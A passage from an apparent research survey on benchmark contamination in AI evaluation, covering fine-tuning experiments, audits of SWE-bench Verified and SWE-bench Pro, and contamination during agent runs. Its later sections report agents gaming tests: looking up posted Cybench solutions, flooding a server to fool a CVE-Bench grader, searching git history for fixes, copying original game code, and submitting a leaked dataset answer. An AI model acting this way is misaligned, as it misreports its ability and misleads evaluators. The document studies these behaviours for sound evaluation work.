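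Spiesberger and colleagues describe these prevalence figures as lower bounds because they searched only the closest matches. The CodeForces figure could also be too high. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a validation sample, though a second model rechecked the pairs the first had flagged. If an error rate of 1.4% remained and the errors were independent, checking 100 candidates per problem would flag 76% of problems that have no real duplicate. The MBPP figure is less likely to be inflated this way, since about 40% of its sampled matches were duplicates.

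Next they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on either exact copies or near-copies of half of a benchmark's questions. They tested it on both halves and on a control, a different benchmark from a related field. The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR (reasoning puzzles in story form), ARC-Challenge (science questions) for ZebraLogic (logic grids), and HumanEval (programming tasks) for MBPP.

| Benchmark | Training | Half with copies in training | Other half | Control |
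|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Regenerated near-copies | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Near-copies in Python | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

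The MuSR result matters most for benchmarks with generators. MuSR's designers produced its stories with a generation procedure, so the half left out of training is in effect a new draw from the same generator. Training on 125 items raised the score on that half by about 20 points, as much as on the items themselves. A redrawn test would therefore not have revealed the training. Training on texts that were close to MuSR only in subject barely helped, so the gain did not come from the topic alone.

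The same pattern is weaker in ZebraLogic, which also uses program-generated puzzles. The ZebraLogic figures are less reliable because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained exact copies of about half of the test, a problem Olmo 3's developers have since fixed. In MBPP, where people wrote the tasks individually, training on exact copies helped almost only with the copied tasks.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their controls give only weak support for calling the MuSR gain shallow. Olmo 3 scored near chance on TrueDetective, so a modest improvement in detective reasoning might not have shown there. ARC-Challenge does not test logic puzzles. On HumanEval, the most suitable control, the model trained on near-copies gained almost 12 points.

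Some of the MuSR gain may also come from the training format. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions, and using a better teacher raised the gains further, so Olmo 3 may have learned how to work through long stories as well as the pattern of these particular stories.

In a last experiment with a smaller dose, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with near-copies of MuSR items, four for each of 125 items. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 all scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than the same models trained without the near-copies. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without near-copies fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes. The dose matches the rate of duplicates they estimated for MBPP, so it is realistic for short Python exercises. It may not be realistic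 for long puzzles, because Olmo 3's data had no natural duplicates of MuSR.

### Reinforcement learning on generated tasks

A public generator is especially valuable for reinforcement learning, which needs many tasks that a program can score. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 small games drawn as grids of text symbols. The model played about 100,000 episodes over 100 updates and improved on unseen seeds in all six groups of games.

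The trained model also scored 63.48% on Reasoning Gym, a separate collection of generated reasoning problems, which was higher than both the original model and versions trained on mathematics or code. This result comes from only one model, but it shows that training on generated tasks can improve performance on tasks from another source.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained a model on four families of household chores in ALFWorld, a text simulator, and held out two others. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat prompting by more than 20 points on new instances of three of the four trained families. On the two held-out families, it scored 58.1% and 36.0%, compared with 42.8% and 21.2% for prompting. These gains were about 15 points, so much of what the model learned carried over, but not all. A training method designed to encourage exploration added roughly another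 23 and 14 points on the held-out families.

Training on one kind of task can transfer well to others. In *ADIAS* (2026), a program used 153 training examples of a single chore, cleaning an object and putting it away, to improve an agent's harness without changing the model. The agent then succeeded on 94.0% of the official test, which covers several kinds of chore, compared with 78.4% for the best competing method. But the chores all share the same commands and take place in similar rooms, so they are more alike than two different software projects are.

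"Unseen" tasks in such results may still belong to categories the model practised in training. *SEED* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a small model's score from 8.2% to 70.9% on six "unseen task categories" in ALFWorld. But ALFWorld has only six categories, and its official unseen split changes the rooms. If the model was trained on the standard ALFWorld tasks, it had practised every category, and the test measured transfer to new rooms.

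Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions generated from 50 templates and tested it on questions from other templates. Its accuracy rose slightly on questions of the same difficulty as the training questions and fell on questions with one more clause.

Developers can also build practice material without the official generator. *Endless Terminals* (2026) describes an automatic system in which a language model writes command-line tasks, the software environment for each and the tests that grade them. OpenAI's o3 then attempts each task 16 times to check that it is solvable. Keeping a benchmark's generator private therefore makes this kind of practice less precise but does not prevent it.

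### When practice on a public generator is legitimate

Practice on the courier generator is legitimate under Whiteson and colleagues' distinction between fit and overfit programs if the score is used only to claim ability on that generator's problems. A customer with exactly those problems wants the agent that has practised on them most. If the score is used to claim general programming ability, the gain from practice has to carry over to other problems.

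Practice also affects comparisons. If one company trained on the generator and another did not, their ranking is a fair guide for the courier customer, but for someone choosing a general coding agent it partly reflects who practised. An evaluator could give all open-weight models the same practice before scoring them. This is rarely possible with commercial models, so their developers would have to disclose whether they used the generator.

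Spiesberger and colleagues discuss an objection to this concern. Developers may aim to cover all common tasks in training, and a model that has practised everything its users need is useful whether or not its skills are general. They accept the point, but want developers to state this aim openly, and they doubt that even perfect coverage of known tasks would amount to handling new ones. The objection is strongest for routine work and weaker for an agent that has to repair an unfamiliar system, where nobody could have generated the practice tasks beforehand.

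### A control that the developer has not practised on

Breadth of practice cannot settle whether a particular model learned the skill, since training on generators carried over well in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others. An evaluator needs a second set of tasks that require the same skill but follow a different pattern:

| Test | A model that memorised public cases | A model that learned the generator's pattern | A model that learned the skill |
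|---|---|---|---|
| Public cases | High | High | High |
| New seeds, same generator | Low | High | High |
| Second, unpublished generator | Low | Low | High |

Real models will fall between these columns, so it is more informative to measure how much of a gain carries over:

$$\rho = \frac{b_1 - b_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

Here a₀ and a₁ are the scores on new draws from the public generator before and after training on it, and b₀ and b₁ are the corresponding scores on the second set. If training raises the first score from 50% to 80% and the second from 45% to 51%, then ρ = 6/30 = 0.2, meaning a fifth of the gain carries over to the second set.

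The published averages give a ρ of about 0.05 for the regenerated near-copies of MuSR and about 1.6 for MBPP, where scores on HumanEval rose more than scores on MBPP itself. Both estimates are very uncertain. The score on TrueDetective changed by 1.0 point with a standard error of about 4.7, so the true ρ for MuSR could be as high as 0.5. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a control on which the model scores well above chance. Given this uncertainty, the control should probably also be larger.

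An outsider usually cannot test a model before and after it practises on the public generator, but can run several models that finished training before the generator came out. If these older models score about 10 points lower on the second set than on the first, that difference reflects the second set's difficulty. A newer model that scores 30 points lower has probably specialised in the public generator. As a safeguard, Angulo and colleagues say the evaluator should decide how to change the tasks before seeing any scores, and report both results with intervals.

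The second test set has to match the claim about the model's skill. To test skill at courier problems in general, an evaluator could use a second generator that clusters the restaurants and limits how many meals the courier can carry. To test skill at optimisation, the second generator would have to produce different problems, such as packing or scheduling. It can supply as many cases as the evaluator needs, but if the same person writes both generators, their cases may share patterns that a model can learn. Tasks from another source, such as a later programming contest, avoid this, but they are less certain to match the original test in difficulty.

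Operators with many task families can instead leave some out of the public release, which takes less work. For example, TeamBench could withhold 50 of its 851 templates and compare each team's results on new seeds of the public templates with its results on the withheld ones. Templates withheld at random should be about as hard as the rest.

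## Audits of public coding benchmarks

Nobody outside the company that makes a commercial model knows what it was trained on, so auditors of public coding benchmarks have to infer this from the model's output. OpenAI audited two such benchmarks and withdrew its support from both, the first because of contamination and faulty tests, and the second because of faulty tasks alone.

### From a resolved issue to a task

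SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. A user had reported that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break. Its pattern for checking usernames ended in `$`, which allows a line break at the end of the text. A developer submitted a pull request, or proposed change, that replaced `$` with `\Z`, which does not allow one, and the project's maintainers accepted it.

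A script turns accepted changes like this one into tasks. Kio (2024), in *SWE-bench-secret*, a thesis at the University of Waterloo, used the same method to build a private counterpart to SWE-bench:

1. Find accepted pull requests that resolve a documented issue and also add or change tests.
2. Restore the project to its state just before the change.
3. Set aside the changes to the test files. The rest of the change is the gold patch.
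4. Run the tests with and without the gold patch, and keep the task only if at least one test fails without it and passes with it.

The agent gets the issue text and the old code but not the tests. It solves the task if the tests that failed now pass and the ones that passed before still do.

This script is a generator, but it takes a project's history as input, whereas the courier generator takes a seed. It therefore only selects from material already on GitHub, including the solutions. Anyone who runs it on the same projects will find much the same tasks. Kio started with about 80,000 pull requests from three popular projects and ended with 457 tasks. Keeping those tasks secret hides which changes were selected but leaves the derivative route open. The script can produce new tasks only when maintainers accept new fixes.

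Old tasks also become harder to rebuild. Some of the projects' lists of required software dated from 2015 and specified exact versions for only some packages. In 2024, the installer combined old versions with new ones and failed, so Kio had to edit the lists before the tests would run.

### What three models could recite

Many SWE-bench tasks were unfair or unclear. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and in August 2024 published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reports one investigation into what models had memorised and another into the tests.

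For the first, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach, rewrite the other model's instructions or write the opening words of that model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the questioned model had revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

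In the clearest published example, the Django username task, GPT-5 gave Gemini only the task identifier, django__django-11099, and asked for the description and the patch. Gemini named the file, the line numbers and both regular expressions that the fix had changed, and correctly gave their new ending. The identifier contains the number of the original pull request, so Gemini could have learned the fix from GitHub or from a copy of the benchmark.

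The other two published examples are weaker than OpenAI suggests. OpenAI says GPT-5.2 produced the exact gold patch for another Django task, in which a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5's hint had already revealed this requirement. GPT-5.2 wrote the right new condition but put it at the top of the function, while the gold patch puts it after lines that look for the username under another field name. With GPT-5.2's version, users could no longer log in to sites that use such a field, for example an email address.

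Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a condition from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the gold patch (the reference fix) only deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix, and an agent working on the task would see them anyway. The quotation shows that Opus had trained on Astropy's code, but it is much weaker evidence that Opus had seen the fix.

OpenAI concludes that all the models it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training. The Gemini example alone makes this hard to dispute for that model. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were strongly contaminated for any model, so the examples can't be used to estimate what share of the 500 tasks is affected. It also deliberately chose models that do not reason at length before answering, while the models at the top of the leaderboard usually do.

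### Tests that reject correct fixes

The second investigation covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details of the implementation that the description did not mention. For example, a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, asks for type hints to appear in diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives the function any other name fails.
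- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description did not ask for. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 often failed, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. This is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research group reports its own runs, gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are faulty and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

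### How recall and faulty tests affect a score

Both findings count against SWE-bench Verified, but the problems push scores in opposite directions. A test that requires an unstated function name lowers the score of a capable model that has never seen the fix, while remembering the fix raises a model's score. The problems also need different remedies, since withholding a benchmark doesn't repair its tests and even a benchmark with perfect tests can leak.

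Recall matters most on the faulty tasks, because it can supply what the description leaves out. In one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that is not clearly specified in the description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes, which makes it derivative contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

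How much recall adds to a total score depends on what the model could have done without it. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model would solve task i without remembering the fix. If it remembers the fixes for a set R of the N tasks, recall adds at most

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in R}(1-q_i)$$

to its expected score. Suppose a model remembers 100 of the 500 fixes but would have solved 90% of those tasks anyway. Recall then adds at most 2 percentage points. If the 100 instead include all 82 faulty tasks, and the model could not have solved any of those by itself, recall could add almost 17 points. These are upper limits because a model can remember a fix imperfectly, as GPT-5.2 did when it put the login check in the wrong place.

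Short fixes are the easiest to memorise, but memorising them probably adds little to a model's score. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. A strong model can usually write such a fix without having seen it, so its ability to recite the Django username patch is almost no evidence that memorisation raised its total score.

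Scores above 83.6% are suspicious because a model can reach them only by passing some of the 82 faulty tasks, which may be impossible without inside knowledge. In September 2026, Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, listed a developer-reported score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only 25 and must have passed at least 57 of the faulty ones. It may have memorized the fixes or become better at guessing what the original developers would have done. OpenAI called the faulty tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so good guesses might solve some of them.

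*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recommends that every leaderboard publish an audit trail that includes leakage checks, the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. For SWE-bench Verified, the second score could cover the 418 tasks in which the audit found no faults. Readers could then see how much of a model's lead depends on the other 82.

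### The three sets in SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng and colleagues built its 1,865 tasks with a similar script but divided them into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and results |
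| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither tasks nor leaderboard results |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Results only |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect developers of commercial models to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons. But the code is on the public web, and outsiders cannot check whether developers leave it out. Like Kio's tasks, the held-out set is secret in a limited sense, because its fixes are public. Only the commercial set keeps models from learning the fixes from public sources, because neither its code nor its fixes were ever public.

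When OpenAI probed SWE-bench Pro in February, it found some contamination, but the cases were much rarer and milder. No model reproduced a complete gold patch word for word. The licences may partly explain this, but the length of the patches probably matters too. The average gold patch in SWE-bench Pro has 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and a model that has seen such a patch is far less likely to reproduce it exactly than it is a two-line fix.

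Deng and colleagues also tried to prevent narrow and wide tests. People rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements based on the tests and, where relevant, named the functions and classes that the tests expect. Engineers then checked every test for relevance.

### A second audit and a withdrawn recommendation

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong the day after OpenAI's recommendation, audited 100 random tasks with help from Claude. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested behaviour. In a task from NodeBB, a program for running web forums, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests still supply an email address, so they never check the new behaviour. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests reject a correct solution because they require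 an operator meaning "is not one of" to return false for a value that is not in the list.

Scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and better models account for only part of the rise. In September 2025, Scale limited agents to 50 turns and capped their costs. According to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, most current runs allow 250 turns with no cost cap. GPT-5's score rose from about 23% to 41.8%, probably because of the longer runs and a higher reasoning setting. If so, about a third of the 57-point rise required no new model. The 80.3% also seems to come from a developer's own harness, since the highest score on Scale's page is 61.5%.

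OpenAI then audited the public set itself and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It probably came out after mid-June 2026, because The Decoder's article about the audit, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, mentions a mid-June event as past. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and earlier attempts by models to flag 286 of the 731 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task several times in its working environment, and a researcher made the final decision. This identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers judged each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public set is broken.

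The faults fell into four groups. Some tests were too strict, some descriptions left out requirements that the tests checked, and some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder mentions a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, whose description asked for one space when the hidden test expected two. In the fourth group, the tests covered too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this group, and the AI agents put 4.1% there. Such tasks raise scores, while the other faults mostly lower them, so the net effect is unclear.

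The 30% figure for SWE-bench Pro is not directly comparable with the 16.4% of all tasks found faulty in SWE-bench Verified. The earlier audit, of SWE-bench Verified, looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so it would have missed most tasks with lenient tests. Both figures could be too low because neither audit reviewed every task closely.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation because of these faults. The second audit reports no new evidence of contamination. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already replaced SWE-bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE in mid-June, after some models copied fixes from the projects' version history.

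OpenAI had a commercial reason to welcome a finding that SWE-bench Pro was flawed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on that benchmark in Artificial Analysis's ranking, but between 64 and 84 on the other tests. However, the tasks are public, so anyone can check the finding, and the LessWrong audit had found the same kinds of fault months earlier. A commenter on that post who had audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

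Scale has since revised the benchmark and, according to Morph, released a validated public set of 642 tasks on 22 September 2026. If these all come from the original 731, Scale removed 89 tasks, far fewer than the 200 to 249 that OpenAI's reviewers rejected. In that case, Scale must have repaired many of the other rejected tasks or disagreed with the reviewers about them.

### Scores on public and private code

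SWE-bench Pro allows a direct comparison between public code and code that has never been online. Many published pairs of scores are misleading, though, because the two runs had different limits. For instance, GPT-5's 41.8% on the public set often appears beside its 14.9% on the commercial set, but its public score was 23.1% when Scale Labs first compared the two sets. The table includes only pairs that seem to come from similar runs. The first two pairs are from Scale Labs, and the other four are from Morph's copy of Scale's leaderboards. The margins on the gaps are calculated from the published uncertainty or the number of tasks, assuming the two scores are independent.

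| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Gap in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 ± 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 ± 7.1 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 ± 7.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 ± 7.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 ± 6.3 |

All six models did worse on the commercial set, and for four of them the gap is larger than chance would easily explain. Scale Labs regards the private scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. But the startups' code may be harder to work with, because a small company can rely on its engineers to remember how things work, while open-source projects need documentation that strangers can follow. Scale found that scores on the public set varied from below 10% on some projects to above 50% on others, so a different choice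 of projects could easily produce a 10-point gap without contamination.

The size of the gap differs between models, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone. GPT-5.4 lost 15.7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 4.8, though their public scores were fairly close. GPT-5.4 may have memorised more of the public projects, or it may be weaker in the languages and styles that the startups use. An older model could serve as a baseline, as in the GSM1k study. But GPT-4o, the oldest model with a score on both sets, solved only 4.9% of the public tasks and 3.6% of the commercial ones, too few to show whether one set is harder.

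The held-out set would give a better comparison because Deng and colleagues designed it to mirror the public set, and its tasks also come from copyleft projects on the public web. The main difference is that Scale never published the held-out tasks as a benchmark. A gap between the public and held-out scores would therefore point to direct contamination, while a gap between the held-out and commercial scores would reflect both the public availability of the code and its difficulty. Scale keeps the held-out set for its own analysis and does not plan to put the results on its public leaderboards.

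Kio's secret tasks produced a much larger drop. Researchers submit an agent, Kio's system runs it on the hidden tasks, and they get back the results and logs with the project names removed. Kio tested two agents, SWE-Agent and AutoCodeRover, both using GPT-4o, on 58 of the 457 tasks:

| Agent | Public tasks | Secret tasks | Secret tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 18.33% | 1.72% | 1 of 58 |
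| AutoCodeRover | 19.00% | 3.45% | 2 of 58 |

An agent with an 18% chance of solving each task would solve one or none of 58 only about once in 9,000 trials, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for the drop. Kio interprets it as a sign that training data may have had an impact.

If the agents had remembered fixes from GPT-4o's training data, they should have done better on the older tasks. Half of the 58 tasks came from 2022 and 2023, and their fixes were on GitHub when GPT-4o's developers collected the data, but the agents solved only tasks from 2024, after the data ended. Kio notes this paradox and suggests that newer code may follow more standard conventions.

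The choice of projects makes even this pattern hard to interpret. One project supplied 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024, and Kio took the older tasks only from the other two projects. The agents may therefore have done better on the newer tasks because that project's tasks were easier. The public tasks may also have been easier from the start. The public scores appear to come from SWE-bench Lite, a simplified subset, since Deng and colleagues give 19% as AutoCodeRover's result on it. Kio chose the secret tasks by year and project, without selecting for simplicity.

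A fairer test would apply the same rules to the same projects and compare fixes made shortly before and shortly after a model's training data ended. The tasks would then be similar in language, documentation and style, although the projects would still change over time. The operator would also have to match the fixes by size, because small, simple bugs may be more common in some periods than in others.

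### Publishing the tests and solutions as well

Tencent has tried to limit contamination without keeping anything secret. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (24 July 2026) describes 260 tasks in programming, web design, office work and security. Tencent publishes the tasks, software environments, harness, tests and reference solutions, though the agent cannot see the tests while it works. SWE-bench also publishes its tests and reference solutions, but Tencent writes its tasks differently.

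SWE-bench gives the agent the original issue text, so a web search for a sentence from it may lead directly to the discussion and the fix. Tencent's writers start from a real code change or business situation and write a new request in the voice of a colleague. In one example, a product manager wants to know whether new checkout text worked better than the old text. The manager asks for sales figures for each group and says that purchases made "long afterward" should not count, but does not name a file or define "long afterward".

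Rewriting a request prevents an agent from finding the source by searching for the request, but doesn't remove the source from the training data. Of the 80 programming tasks, 34 come from real changes to projects such as Django and Flask, and their reference solutions are the original developers' fixes. A model trained on Django may recognise the code even if the request is new. The other 46 tasks have no original fix that a model could have memorised. Of these, 24 use a partial rebuild of a known library, written without copying its code, and 22 use invented data and files.

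After publication, all 260 tasks are open to direct contamination. Tencent plans to replace the tasks periodically, but *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* acknowledges that new versions reduce this exposure without eliminating it. Tencent also offers optional canary strings, which are unique markers for detecting the files in a later model's training data. They work only if developers look for them, and they are lost if somebody copies a solution without them.

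Leaked tests could be especially useful to a model because the requests are vague. Tencent leaves out details such as the exact output format and the treatment of unusual cases, as real colleagues do, and expects the agent to find the answers in the files. But the tests enforce one intended interpretation. If the files don't specify how long "long afterward" is, the task has the same fault that OpenAI found in the SymPy example, and a model that has seen the tests will have the answer. Tencent's check before release would not catch this fault. It confirms that the untouched files score at most 0.3 and that the reference solution scores 1, but the reference solution would follow the same interpretation as the tests.

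Full publication at least lets outsiders look for such faults. They can compare each request with its tests, try other reasonable interpretations of the request, and report any that fail the tests. With a secret benchmark, they have to trust the operator to do this.

### New tasks without an existing fix

Benchmark designers can keep models from relying on memorised fixes, without buying private code, by asking for features that nobody has built yet. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) contains 199 tasks on Scorch, an open-source program for calculations with large arrays of numbers. Most of the tasks ask for new features, such as a way to multiply two lists made up mostly of zeros. A language model helped write the task descriptions, and Yan and Kjolstad inspected all of them. The tasks do not appear to come from changes that Scorch's developers had already made, so there should be no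 original fix to memorise.

The new features also have no ready-made tests, so the agent writes its own. The agent passes if those tests succeed and it has not broken any of Scorch's existing tests, which use random inputs. An agent that writes weak tests can therefore pass with a poor feature. Yan and Kjolstad looked for empty or weakened tests in a separate audit, and they warn that a pass does not prove that the feature is complete.

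Yan and Kjolstad argue that there is less incentive to memorise one solution when any patch with the right behaviour can pass, though they acknowledge that successful patches could still enter training data. SWE-bench also accepts any patch that passes its tests, so the lack of an existing fix seems to be the more important protection against memorisation. Yan and Kjolstad weakened that protection by publishing the agents' patches and the full records of the agents' work. The two strongest agents together passed 168 of the 199 tasks, so later models can train on a passing solution to each of those 168.

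When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, it asked for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, partly meets this request. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers of open-source projects write criteria for whether they would accept a change. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores 0. This approach addresses the faulty tests more directly than the contamination, since the tasks still come from existing code repositories.

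Cognition deliberately made the new version harder, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%. Grok may have had more exposure to the older tasks, or it may be worse at large changes, but these scores aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

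## Answers obtained during the run

Acquired, or run-time, contamination occurs when an agent with a command line or a browser looks up a fix during the test. A model can recite a memorised fix only if it was in the training data, but an agent can look up a fix that appeared after the model's training ended.

Whether a score is contaminated depends on the run as well as the benchmark. Suppose an operator gives an agent the same repair task twice, first with internet access and then without. In the first run, the agent downloads the current version of the library and copies the repaired function, which contaminates the score. In the second, it has to work out the repair itself.

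Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's designers cannot guarantee that future scores will be free of acquired contamination, so whoever reports a score has to describe the conditions of the run. In their survey, 21 documents reported an evaluation in which the system could reach outside information, but only one clearly stated a safeguard, such as blocking the network or reviewing the logs. The count is approximate because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed about this item.

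### Finding the answer and fooling the grader

CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for grader gaming and "solution contamination". It uses the second term for cases where an agent accesses information that gives away the solution and would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. Angulo and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the agent's action changed what the agent knew about the answer or what the grader did with the answer. Isolating the agent helps prevent solution contamination, but preventing grader gaming requires a better grader.

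Two of CAISI's cases show the difference between looking up a solution and gaming the grader. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 downloaded a solution that a competitor had posted online, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found. CAISI counted three successes of this kind for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. In a CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a particular software flaw to put a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding. The grader accepted this, which counts as grader gaming because GPT-4o had learned nothing about the intended solution.

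Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that solution contamination led to a successful solution in 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, and that grader gaming did so in 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs. They describe these figures as lower bounds. The figures also pool many models, most of which never looked up an answer, so the rate for a single recent model could be higher.

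CAISI counts a case as cheating even if nobody told the model the rule. CAISI's *Background* explains that a score is misleading whenever a model bypasses what the evaluator meant to test, whatever the model understood. Such cases also distort comparisons between models, because a model that keeps to the intended task is at a disadvantage to one that doesn't.

### Later fixes in the version history

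An agent can sometimes find the answer without the internet. Programmers use git to record changes to a project. SWE-bench gives the agent the old files, but the git history in the same folder may still contain later changes, including the fix. Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching this history.

In CAISI's logs, Claude Opus 4 searched a project's history for a string of numbers from the tests and found a later change to related tests. CAISI found no run in which Opus 4 had read the actual fix for its task. Other agents may have benefited more from seeing later changes, since Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which blocking access to those changes lowered measured performance.

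CAISI made a similar mistake itself when it left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could open, and some agents found the flag.

### The same tasks with and without the internet

*GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared open and sealed runs directly. Its 72 tasks are in Godot, an open-source program for making games. In each task, the agent writes a missing part of a game's rules and can try it on one visible scenario. The grader then runs the code on hidden scenarios in which seeds set the numbers.

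In one task, the designers removed the character-movement code from a public project called AMSG. In the visible scenario, the character climbs a step from one side. In a hidden one, it approaches from the other side and meets a wall too high to climb.

The hidden scenarios catch many faulty programs. In an audit of 36 tasks, 418 of the 488 submissions that failed the full test would have passed if the grader had used only the visible scenario. However, the hidden scenarios cannot show whether an agent wrote the code itself. The instructions name AMSG, so an agent with internet access can look up the original project and copy the missing part.

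Che and colleagues ran five agent-model pairs on the 23 tasks set in larger projects, with and without network access. Four of the five pairs retrieved original source code, and all four scored higher with network access. The researchers read a selection of the logs and found direct copying.

The logs are stronger evidence than the scores. If network access made no difference, all four scores would still rise by chance about one time in 16, ignoring ties. Results also vary between identical runs. In the three pairings that Che and colleagues ran three times on all 72 tasks, 26% to 36% of tasks had mixed outcomes. Some of the gain could also have come from legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading Godot's documentation.

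### Answers found by searching

Search agents, which answer questions by reading web pages, have the same problem with public question sets. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three of Perplexity's agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. For about 3.4% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face. One agent noticed that its answer differed from the dataset's and submitted the dataset's answer instead.

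When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies there added only about half a point to the full score. Hugging Face was probably not the only source of copied answers, because scores were also lower when the agents could use only pages from before the benchmark's release. However, that restriction may also have removed legitimate information.

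Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers anywhere on the web. They ran Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions and had a language model judge whether the pages the agent opened gave away the answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the judge found such pages for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%). On the other five sets, the share ranged from about 1% to 8%.

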